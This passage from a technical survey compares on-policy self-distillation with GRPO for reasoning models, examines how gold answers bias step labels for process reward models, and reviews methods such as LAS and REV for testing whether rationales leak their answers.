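Zhao, Xie and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 problems and compared OPSD with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the InTRO comparison. For each problem, OPSD used one solution of at most 1,024 tokens, and GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with 12 attempts per problem.

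| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO, best (%) | OPSD, best (%) | OPSD, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

The "best" columns overstate both methods' performance, because the researchers used the test scores to pick each test's checkpoint. After a fixed 100 steps, OPSD was well ahead of GRPO's best result on the smallest model but behind it on the other two. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three training runs per method, again choosing checkpoints by test score. OPSD led by 3.4 points at 1.7B and 0.3 at 8B but trailed by 0.7 at 4B.

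GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all eight attempts earn the same reward. On Qwen3-1.7B, this affected more than half of its batches within 100 steps. OPSD still gets a signal from such problems. OPSD saves time by needing fewer steps, although each step takes longer despite generating fewer tokens. Robert and Qader cite a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which, at equal budgets, an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

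### Losses in models that think at length

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied OPSD to five models that reason at length before answering, and all five became less accurate on the same three competition sets. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8% (a relative drop of 17%), and OLMo-7B-Think's fell the least, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

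The conflict with the earlier results comes largely from different uses of Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model deliberates in a separate block before it answers. Zhao, Xie and colleagues switched it off while the student wrote its training solutions and on for the tests. Kaur and colleagues left it on throughout. They also tried both settings on Qwen3-4B, which started at 59.1%. Its score fell to 53.2% after training with thinking on, but was almost unchanged, at 59.0%, after training with thinking off. The harm thus appears when the teacher scores the deliberation itself.

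Another experiment shows that the solution, rather than distillation itself, is responsible. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, that saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher's prompt also included the solution. Both runs cut training solutions off at 4,096 tokens, so this limit alone cannot explain the loss. The OPSD-trained models matched or beat the originals when the tests allowed only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but fell behind when the tests allowed long reasoning.

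Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop in accuracy at "forks", positions where no next token has a probability of 0.25 or more. Showing Qwen3-4B the full solution lowered the median share of forks in its thinking from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In one solution that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a log-probability 12.7 lower than the student did, compared with a difference of 1.3 in the toy example. The student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per thousand tokens after learning from the larger teacher with the solution, and 3.79 times after learning from the same teacher without it. The researchers do not claim that losing these forks caused the drop in accuracy.

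Average accuracy can also rise while the student's reasoning narrows. Robert and Qader cite work by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### What to show the teacher

Developers can change the teacher's context without changing the student's input or the loss. For the jacket problem, the options might look like this:

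| Context | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|
| Full solution | All four lines of chain A |
| Partial solution | The same lines with some tokens hidden |
| Plan | Subtract the discount, then add tax to the reduced price |
| Category | A percentage problem about a price |
| Step-aligned critique | The student's own lines, with only the wrong ones rewritten |
| Execution feedback | For a program that computes the total, the error message or failed test |

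When the teacher sees a full solution, its predictions depend on that solution's approach. Saadi and Wang kept the problem and the student's text fixed and replaced one correct solution with another. In one example, only one of the teacher's five most likely next tokens remained in the top five. To reduce this dependence, they average the teacher's distributions over four copies of the solution, each with a different random 30% or 40% of its tokens hidden. On four models, this scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than OPSD with the full solution. The comparison is weaker for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B because their OPSD baselines are identical to those Zhao, Xie and colleagues published, which suggests that Saadi and Wang did not rerun them.

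Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the solution with a plan listing the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of operations. The plan beat the full solution by 1.8 to 2.6 points at the three model sizes, and appeals to an unseen solution fell to 0.5% on training problems and 0.4% on held-out ones. But the accuracy gain depends on the choice of checkpoint. When the researchers used the single checkpoint with the best average for each method, the plan was 0.7 points behind at 1.7B, level at 4B and 0.7 ahead at 8B.

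Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, using a large model to reduce each solution, 657 tokens on average, to a named strategy (39 tokens), a description of the problem that commits to no method (25) or just a category (18). Averaged over three training runs, the description and the category beat the full solution by 0.2 to 1.7 points at 4B and 8B parameters, depending on how the researchers chose checkpoints. At 1.7B, they had no advantage. The differences are small for a test of 90 problems, but it is striking that an 18-token category could replace a worked solution.

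Robert and Qader report larger gains for the last two options. Kara and Ersoy found that showing the teacher a step-aligned critique, which another model has to write, beat showing it the full solution by 5.3 points. The full solution changed the teacher's probabilities at every token, including those in correct steps, whereas the critique changed them only where the student had gone wrong. Hübotter and colleagues used execution feedback on programming problems and reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

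Robert and Qader propose that information helps if the student could reconstruct it from the problem. They tentatively rank the answer alone as the riskiest context. But in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the answer alone did less damage than the full solution, so the amount a context reveals also seems to matter.

### Teachers that see only the problem

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) audited OPSD by training students with two kinds of teacher, one that saw the problem and the solution and one that saw only the problem. Both teachers ran in thinking mode, while the student wrote its solutions with thinking off. So even the problem-only teacher differed from the student, though the two had started with the same weights.

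After 100 updates, the researchers tested the students on five sets of competition problems. With thinking off, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7B parameters, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, although the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. After 20 updates, the students whose teachers saw the solution had been ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points. With thinking on, the differences after 100 updates were small and went in both directions.

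The largest gains came from using a model's thinking mode to improve its answers without thinking, a pattern Qiu and Agarwal call "reasoning arbitrage". This does not require the teacher to see a solution, so an accuracy gain from OPSD does not show that the student learned the solution's reasoning.

The teachers could use the solutions. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in 12 attempts, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 1.1% to 64.2%, while seeing a solution to a different problem raised it only to 1.7%. Seeing the solution also helped teachers of all three sizes recover from a student's error. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked these teachers whether a partial solution was correct so far, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error.

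The token probabilities were no better at identifying errors. In most settings, the teacher and student diverged about as much on correct solutions as on incorrect ones. OPSD gives feedback on every token, but a large divergence does not mean that the step is wrong.

The audit also contains evidence that showing the teacher the solution can help. Purified OPSD, a variant by other researchers, reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. With both teacher and student in thinking mode, it finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting models, while standard OPSD finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. A teacher that saw only the problem could not have produced this gain, because it would have had the same input and weights as the student, making the loss zero.

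### Withholding or replacing the solution

To measure what the solution contributes, researchers need to repeat the training with the solution withheld from the teacher or replaced by one for another problem. The starting model, problems, thinking modes, number of updates and random seeds should stay the same. If A is the trained student's accuracy, then

effect of the solution = A(correct solution) − A(withheld or replaced).

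The usual comparison with the starting model can mislead because it doesn't show whether a teacher without the solution would have done better. In longer runs by Qiu and Agarwal with 4B and 8B models, teachers that saw the solution raised accuracy on held-out problems with thinking off by 5.7 to 10.7 points, while teachers that saw only the problem raised it by 16.0 to 22.7 points.

Withholding the solution is an uninformative control when the teacher and student use the same thinking mode, because no training then takes place. Replacing it with another solution still changes the teacher's probabilities, so this control can show whether any solution-like text would have had the same effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran it for their plans with a 4B model. Plans for the wrong problems gave 61.8%, the same as the untrained model, and the right plans gave 64.3%, so the content of the plans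 mattered there. The two controls may otherwise be similar. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a teacher with the solution left blank was about as close to the fully informed teacher as one with an unrelated solution.

The result of such a control may not carry over to other training set-ups. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) compared training with several kinds of reference to training with none. In both model families it tested, changing the solutions the student trained on could reverse the transfer from the same references.

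A positive effect also does not show whether the solution's reasoning helped or only its final answer. Another run, with a teacher that sees only the answer, can separate the two. In the main runs by Tian and colleagues, students taught this way scored within 0.2 points of those taught with the full solution at 4B and 8B, but 1.8 points lower at 1.7B.

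## Labelling the steps

Training a PRM requires step labels, unlike on-policy self-distillation. Developers get these labels from people, from sampled completions, or from a model acting as a judge. Developers usually show the gold answer to the labeller, use a program to check completions against it, or include it in the judge's prompt. The gold answer can distort the labels differently in each case.

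### Human labels in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a public dataset of human labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral.

The researchers define "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. In the appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step must also make progress towards the solution. Under the second definition, "the jacket costs $80 before the discount" is neutral and "80 − 12 = 68" is positive, so the label records progress as well as correctness. The researchers didn't decide how to count neutral steps until they used the PRM, which selected solutions best when neutral steps counted as positive.

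In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions stalled in reasonable remarks that made no progress. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both methods then show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only its location. It also keeps the amount of labelling work similar, since a person who cannot just check the final answer has to find the first mistake anyway. However, later steps get no labels. In chain C of the jacket example, a labeller would reject "15% of 80 is 14" and never reach the incorrect tax.

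Labellers saw the final answer to each problem but no reference solution. The researchers withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one method, and showed final answers because these can help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings.

The way the researchers chose solutions made the final answer more revealing. Over ten rounds, they ranked new solutions with their latest PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels would be informative. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in the first. A labeller who compared the end of a solution with the answer on the screen would usually find a mismatch, and so know there was an error before judging any step. Even a labeller who never looked ahead could learn from experience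 that about seven in eight solutions failed.

Knowing that the final answer is wrong can make a labeller search harder for the error. It can also lead the labeller to reject an unusual but sound step because they expect to find a mistake, and labelling then stops before the real error. When the final answer is right, a labeller may read too leniently and miss errors that cancel each other out. Lightman and colleagues report no comparison with labellers who worked without the answer, so the size of these effects is unknown.

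The 75% agreement figure in their appendix is the pass mark for a screening test, and it does not measure how often labellers agreed with each other. Before the second phase, each candidate labelled 30 questions on which the researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. Only candidates who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time could join. The researchers later mixed 10 to 20 such problems into each round and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

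### Monte Carlo labels in Math-Shepherd

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labellers with sampling. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimated it as follows:

1. They take a solution and cut it off after step sᵢ.
2. Another model, the completer, writes N continuations from that point. The gold answer is not in its input.
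3. A program compares the final answers a₁, …, a_N with the gold answer a*.
4. The hard label is 1 if any aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction that match, (1/N) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a*].

Wang and colleagues labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using eight completions per step from LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model. They trained their PRM on hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn these as a choice between two tokens.

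If each of N independent completions succeeds with probability q, the hard label is positive with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For example, if the completer recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, then with eight completions the step gets a positive label with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. If the completer succeeds only 30% of the time after a correct step on a harder problem, that step gets a negative label with probability 0.7⁸ = 0.06.

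| Completions | Wrong step, 20% success: chance of a positive label | Correct step, 30% success: chance of a negative label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.003 |

More sampling thus makes correct steps less likely to be mislabelled, but it also makes the wrong step almost certain to be labelled positive. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in their hard labels, which became less accurate beyond four completions, a decline they attributed to false positives. False positives are especially likely on multiple-choice questions, because guesses often succeed.

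Soft labels keep more information than hard labels. In the example, they average 0.2 for the wrong step and 0.3 for the correct one. But with only eight completions per step, the wrong step gets an equal or higher label about 43% of the time by chance. More completions would make both estimates more precise, but they would still only estimate success rates, and a rate of 0.3 can mean either a correct step on a hard problem or a wrong step that the completer often repairs.

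### Prospects of success and validity

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that a Monte Carlo label depends on which model continues from a step, when the step's correctness should not. After "15% of 80 is 14", a strong completer may correct the 14 to 12 and reach $74.80. A weak completer may start from the correct discount and then get the tax wrong. The label measures how likely a particular completer is to succeed from a particular point.

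Monte Carlo labels can also reward leakage. If a solution opens with "The answer is 74.80", as chain B does, most completions will probably end with that number. The line would then get a soft label near 1, although it derives nothing. A wrong number there would probably get a label near 0, so the method distinguishes right answers from wrong ones without requiring reasoning.

The gold answer can also reach the completer through its training data. Wang and colleagues trained one completer on the GSM8K training set and another on the same set without the questions they used to check the labels. The second completer's labels agreed much less with human judgments, and they concluded that completers benefit from learning the questions in advance. But a completer that remembers an answer may reach it even from a wrong step.

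Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, try to correct for the difficulty of the problem. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it:

Pₜ = MC(after step t) / MC(before step t),

where MC is the fraction of completions that reach the gold answer. The label is positive if Pₜ is at least 0.8. Suppose the rate before a step is 0.3. A correct step that leaves it at 0.3 has a ratio of 1 and gets a positive label, while a wrong step that lowers it to 0.2 has a ratio of 0.67 and gets a negative one. Hard labels would usually have accepted both. The method needs fairly precise rates, so the researchers sample 32 to 128 completions per step, with the most on the hardest problems.

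They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on those without. Using the ratio raised the average F1 from 73.2 with hard labels to 75.2, but requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered it to 72.3. The gain therefore depends on the threshold, and the researchers compared thresholds on the same benchmark.

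The ratio still measures how a step changes the chance of success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues want a positive step to be both correct and beneficial, so a valid but roundabout step can fail. If such a step lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.6, its ratio is 0.67, the same as for the wrong step above. A step that leaks the answer would raise the success rate and pass easily.

To handle recoveries, Xie and colleagues use a model to check whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. If this check caught three quarters of the recoveries in the earlier example, the success rate after the wrong step would fall from 20% to 5%, and the step's chance of a positive hard label would fall from 0.83 to 0.34. The check would miss errors that cancel, as in chain C, because no later step explicitly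 corrects them.

This also doesn't help with correct steps after which every completion fails. For these, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the labels, replace each label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set amount with that score, and train again. They assume that a label is more likely to be wrong when the PRM's score differs greatly from it. If the PRM has learned a systematic error from the labels, another round of replacement and training may reinforce it.

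### Judges with the answer in the prompt

A model can also label steps by reading a solution and identifying the first wrong step, which avoids sampling completions from every step. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *VersaPRM* to train a PRM for subjects such as law and philosophy, where PRMs trained on mathematics had brought little or no benefit.

Their judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labelled the steps in 84,098 solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Its prompt defined good, acceptable and bad steps and included the gold answer. Steps before the first bad step were labelled 1, and that step was labelled −1. As in PRM800K, later steps got no label.

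Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of these solutions by hand. They agreed with the judge on 83% of the 30 solutions it had passed and 70% of the 60 it had faulted. When they removed both the definitions and the gold answer from the prompt, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. They conclude that both matter, but the experiment does not show how much the answer contributes, because they removed the two together.

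With the shorter prompt, agreement in the first group fell from about 25 solutions to two, so the judge must have faulted at least 23 solutions that the researchers considered sound. The additions to the prompt therefore mainly prevented false alarms in this group.

### Critiques that match known labels

Developers can train a PRM to write out an argument before giving each verdict, as some judges do. Such a PRM is called generative. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept only the critiques that met their format and length limits and whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They trained their PRM, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 of these critiques, which required about 8,000 step labels. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych report in *SPARE* that another generative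 PRM, R-PRM, used the same kind of filter.

The filter works like rejection sampling, with step labels in place of the gold answer. It checks the verdicts but not the arguments for them, so a critique can pass with a bad reason for a correct verdict. If a solution has no errors, a superficial critique that marks every step correct would pass. Khalifa and colleagues note that some spurious critiques may remain. The filter also carries over any bias in the human labels, including bias from labellers knowing the final answers.

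Matching every step is still a much better test than matching the outcome. Khalifa and colleagues also tried keeping every critique whose last verdict was right about the solution's final answer. This filter kept 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 for the step-by-step filter, but the PRM trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions.

Rizvi and colleagues object that filtering against human step labels requires the labels developers are trying to produce. Zhao, Liu and colleagues avoid this by using their Monte Carlo ratios. QwQ-32B analyses each step, writes code to check it, reads the output and names the first wrong step. The researchers keep a solution only if every verdict agrees with the ratio-based label, which removes about 51% of the data. A judge and a completer often err for different reasons, so their agreement is useful evidence. But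 the filter will keep a wrong step labelled as correct if the step looks plausible to the judge and the completer usually recovers from it.

### Judges that rationalize a label

Comparing verdicts with known labels cannot show whether a judge examined the evidence or began with a conclusion and found reasons for it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged summaries of documents. In most tests, the judge compared two paraphrases written by the same model. Source labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The paraphrases had essentially the same content, so these labels gave the judge no good reason to change its verdict.

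In one test, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then saw the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, it changed its verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Asking it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference (76% to 82%). The researchers then had the judge write notes with quotations before giving any verdict, and base its scores only on those notes, which it could not edit. With this method, it changed its verdict in 5% to 22% of cases.

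Some of this stability may come from ties. Without labels, the judge with locked notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of pairs, while the judge with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie was the right verdict for such similar summaries, but a judge that mostly declares ties has fewer preferences to reverse. The effect of the labels was also inconsistent, and swapped labels alone hardly moved the ordinary judge towards the summary the labels favoured. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

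The labels in this experiment identified the supposed author, not whether a step was correct. A gold answer, however, is relevant evidence. If a solution's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong or missing, so a judge may be right to reconsider after seeing the gold answer. For step labelling, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a judge is less able to reshape its evidence later if it records that evidence first.

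### For and against showing the answer

The main argument for showing the judge the gold answer is that it should miss fewer errors. If the judge approves every step of a solution with a wrong final answer, the mismatch with the gold answer shows that it missed an error, and it can recheck the steps.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on training. They used Qwen3-32B to label about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems by several methods, then trained 14-billion-parameter PRMs on each set of labels. The table gives the PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench.

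| How the judge labelled the solutions | PRM that gives verdicts only | PRM that also writes reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check without the answer | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check with the answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote on each step over 16 checks without the answer | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Showing the answer improved the score of a single check by 2.5 and 3.4 points. Voting among checks made without the answer did better still, so developers can leave the answer out if they have the computing power to run more checks. But the comparison does not include a vote among 16 checks made with the answer, which might have scored higher than either, so it does not show that the answer is harmful.

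Rahman and colleagues attribute the lower score of the single informed check to anchoring. They argue that a judge given the outcome accepts flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when it is wrong. PRM800K's labellers faced the same risk. A vote among informed judges would not remove it if they all had the same bias.

Showing a judge a full reference solution does not guarantee that it will find errors either. Rizvi and colleagues had Llama-3 8B match each step to the relevant parts of a reference solution before judging it. Among steps that corresponded to a single part, this judge caught 70% of the wrong ones, while Monte Carlo labels caught 85%. The judge accepted 84% of the correct steps, compared with 67% for Monte Carlo labels. The comparison did not include a judge that had not seen the reference solution, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reference.

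A mismatch with the gold answer shows that an error exists, but not where it is. A judge that is shown the mismatch may stop marking every step correct and instead mark the wrong step as the error. For training a PRM on individual steps, replacing a missed error with a misplaced label is a smaller improvement than it appears.

### Judging blind before revealing the answer

A developer can use the gold answer to find missed errors without letting it influence the first verdict:

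1. The judge sees the problem and the solution but not the gold answer. It names the first wrong step, if any, and records how it checked each step. If the budget allows, several independent checks vote on each step.
2. The developer saves these verdicts and notes so that later ones cannot overwrite them.
3. A program compares the solution's final answer with the gold answer.
4. The developer uses the result to decide which solutions need another check.

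| Blind verdict | Final answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Correct | Keep the labels |
| Error found | Wrong | Keep the labels |
| No error | Wrong | Reveal the gold answer and ask for a second look |
| Error found | Correct | Check again without revealing the answer, or ask a person |

When the judge rechecks a solution after seeing the gold answer, it should identify a particular step and explain why that step is wrong without appealing to the gold answer. For example, it should write "The tax should be 6.80, because 10% of 68 is 6.80" rather than "this step leads to the wrong total". If the judge finds no such step, a person can check the solution or the developer can discard it, since the gold answer may be wrong or the program may have misread the solution's final answer.

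Chain C belongs in the last row if the judge notices the incorrect discount, even though the chain's total is correct. Chain B may also end up there if the blind judge rejects its unsupported opening line. A judge with the gold answer in its prompt could accept that line just because the numbers match.

Labels in the first two rows can still be wrong. A blind judge may miss two errors that cancel, or blame the wrong step in a flawed solution. Checking a random sample by hand would roughly show how often this happens. The full procedure combines the locked notes from Tapwal and colleagues with the blind votes from Rahman and colleagues, and limits the reveal to solutions in which the judge has certainly missed something or the gold answer is in doubt. None of these experiments tested the full procedure on step labels.

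Human labellers could follow the same order, marking a solution before they see the final answer and revising their labels afterwards. Seeing the answer would still help them correct their misunderstandings, which was Lightman and colleagues' reason for showing it. Keeping both sets of labels would let researchers measure how much the answer influenced them.

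## Testing whether a rationale gives away its answer

Someone who writes a rationale after seeing the answer may reveal that answer through wording alone. The best-known dataset of such rationales is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. Crowd workers saw both sentences and the label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation.

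One worker explained an entailment by writing that a man leaning over a pickup truck "implies that he is touching it", where the word "implies" gives the label away. The explanation "A woman is a person" doesn't reveal the label because, as Camburu and colleagues point out, it correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

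Explanations of the second sort must be rare in the dataset, because a classifier that read only the explanations correctly predicted the label for 96.83% of the test pairs. A model that read both sentences but no explanation reached about 84%. Later accounts give other figures for explanation-only accuracy, such as about 90% in Zhao's (2026) university lecture *Reasoning Annotation*, but the original measurement is the one to use.

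Camburu and colleagues had already looked for explanations that followed a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and collected new ones for the 11% that did. But the rules for highlighting also depended on the label. Workers had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, and could mark only words in the hypothesis for a neutral pair, so a model could recognise a neutral pair from the lack of highlights in the premise. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that a model trained partly on the highlighted words alone predicted the label from them with nearly 100% accuracy, probably because of leakage.

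### Asking people

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied two sets of rationales for CommonsenseQA, the five-option test from the STaR experiments. CoS-E rationales are short and often careless, while those in ECQA are longer and explain why each option is right or wrong. Three raters judged each of 120 rationales per set, settling disagreements by majority vote.

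| Check | CoS-E (%) | ECQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judged that the rationale leaks the answer | 51.67 | 89.17 |
| Raters judged the same 120 rationales in an earlier round | 43.3 | 83.3 |
| Raters picked the right option without seeing the question (100 other rationales) | 43.0 | 78.0 |

The first two rows differ by six to eight points even though the rationales were the same. In the earlier round, the raters agreed only weakly with one another (a kappa of 0.26 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.73 when raters had to guess the answer instead of giving an opinion about leakage, so guessing is the better way to use human raters.

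Leakage and usefulness are separate properties. The ECQA rationales leaked more than the CoS-E ones, but in the earlier round raters found helpful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and only 30.0% of the CoS-E ones.

### Three classifiers

A developer can run a similar test on a whole dataset without raters:

1. Split the data by problem, so that no problem appears in both the training and the test part.
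2. Train one classifier on the input, one on the rationale and one on both. Use the same starting model for all three.
3. Compare their accuracies on the test part with each other and with the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label.

On multiple-choice questions, the rationale classifier should see the options but not the question. Open-ended problems, such as finding the price of the jacket, have no fixed list of labels, so a language model can replace the classifier by reading the rationale and stating the answer.

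Here are invented accuracies for three datasets with three equally common labels, where guessing gives 33%:

| Dataset | Input only (%) | Rationale only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 96 | 97 |
| Q | 70 | 52 | 88 |
| R | 70 | 34 | 70 |

In dataset P, the rationale alone almost determines the label, and adding the input raises accuracy by one point. This is the pattern to expect from e-SNLI. In dataset Q, neither the rationale nor the input is enough alone, but accuracy is much higher with both, so the rationales contain information that a reader has to combine with the problem. In dataset R, the rationales neither leak the answer nor improve accuracy when added to the input. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about three points, so smaller differences mean little.

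Zhao recommends a simpler rule that uses only the first two columns. If the rationale classifier does much worse than the input classifier, the rationales are probably safe. If it does about as well, someone should inspect them, and if it does better, nobody should train on them. The verdict therefore depends on how accurate the input classifier is. If a stronger model raised the input-only accuracy for dataset P from 70% to 99%, the same rationales would move from "do not use" to "inspect".

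### Why a good derivation fails the test

Zhao's justification for the rule, that a classifier that doesn't see the problem can succeed only through leaked cues, is wrong for complete derivations. Chain A of the jacket example restates every number it needs from the problem and ends with "68 + 6.80 = 74.80", so anyone who reads it learns the answer, and would even if the last number were missing. A derivation that did not determine its answer would have a gap. Some tests of whether an answer depends on the written steps count it in a chain's favour if the steps are enough to determine the answer.

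High accuracy from the rationale alone shows that the text determines the answer, but not whether it derives the answer or just states it. Low accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. If the rationale is "the second option is right", a classifier can't identify the answer without seeing the options, but can read it off directly once they are included.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. They say that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, and they want to know what an explanation contributes besides the leak.

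### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Their measure, LAS, uses a simulator, which is a model (or a person) that tries to predict another model's output ŷ from the input x and the explanation e. To audit a dataset, a developer can put the gold label in place of ŷ. Let 1[ŷ | x, e] be 1 if the simulator is right when it sees both and 0 if it is wrong, and define 1[ŷ | x] and 1[ŷ | e] in the same way for the input alone and the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if 1[ŷ | e] = 1. Within each group, the measure is the average gain from adding the explanation to the input:

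LAS₁ = average of (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]) over leaking explanations,

LAS₀ = the same average over non-leaking explanations,

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose a dataset has 100 explanations, 80 of which leak:

| Group | Explanations | Right with input and explanation | Right with input alone | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 56 | +0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 9 | 12 | −0.15 |

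Over all 100 explanations, the simulator gains 21 correct predictions, or 0.21. The LAS is (0.30 − 0.15)/2 = 0.075, because the 20 non-leaking explanations, which tend to mislead the simulator, count as much as the 80 leaking ones. Equal weighting keeps a large leaking group from dominating the result, but it also makes half the score depend on 20 examples.

The method assumes that the simulator correctly identifies which explanations leak. Three of the researchers checked this by doing the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. They could predict the output from 87 (41%) of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as non-leaking. The simulator can also class a non-leaking explanation as leaking if it guesses the output correctly by chance. With three labels, a simulator that got no information from the explanations would still class about a third of them as leaking.

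A more basic problem is that averaging over two groups does not remove the leak from the leaking group. If the simulator answers incorrectly from the input alone but correctly when given the explanation "the answer is neutral", that explanation gets the maximum score of +1. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

LAS also cannot detect whether a writer knew the answer. Hase and colleagues compared models that wrote an explanation from the input alone with models that were shown each possible answer and wrote an explanation for it. On CommonsenseQA, the better model of the first type scored 3.8 percentage points, the better model of the second type scored 10.3, and human explanations scored 14.7. Explanations written for a given answer can therefore help a simulator more than those written from the input alone, regardless of how they affect a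 student model trained on them.

### Information beyond a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with an empty one. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty rationale b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It combines the question and the answer and gives no reason. The researchers train one model, g′, to predict the label from b, and another, g, to predict it from b and the actual rationale r. The score is

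REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y),

where g[r, b](y) is the probability that g gives to the label y. If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.80 and the rationale raises this to 0.95, the score is log(0.95/0.80), or about 0.17. A rationale that only repeats b leaves the probability at 0.80 and scores 0. One that argues for another option might lower it to 0.40 and would score −0.69. On ECQA, REV gave the empty rationales a low score, as intended, while LAS scored them quite high.

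A rationale can get a positive REV score by giving new support for a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

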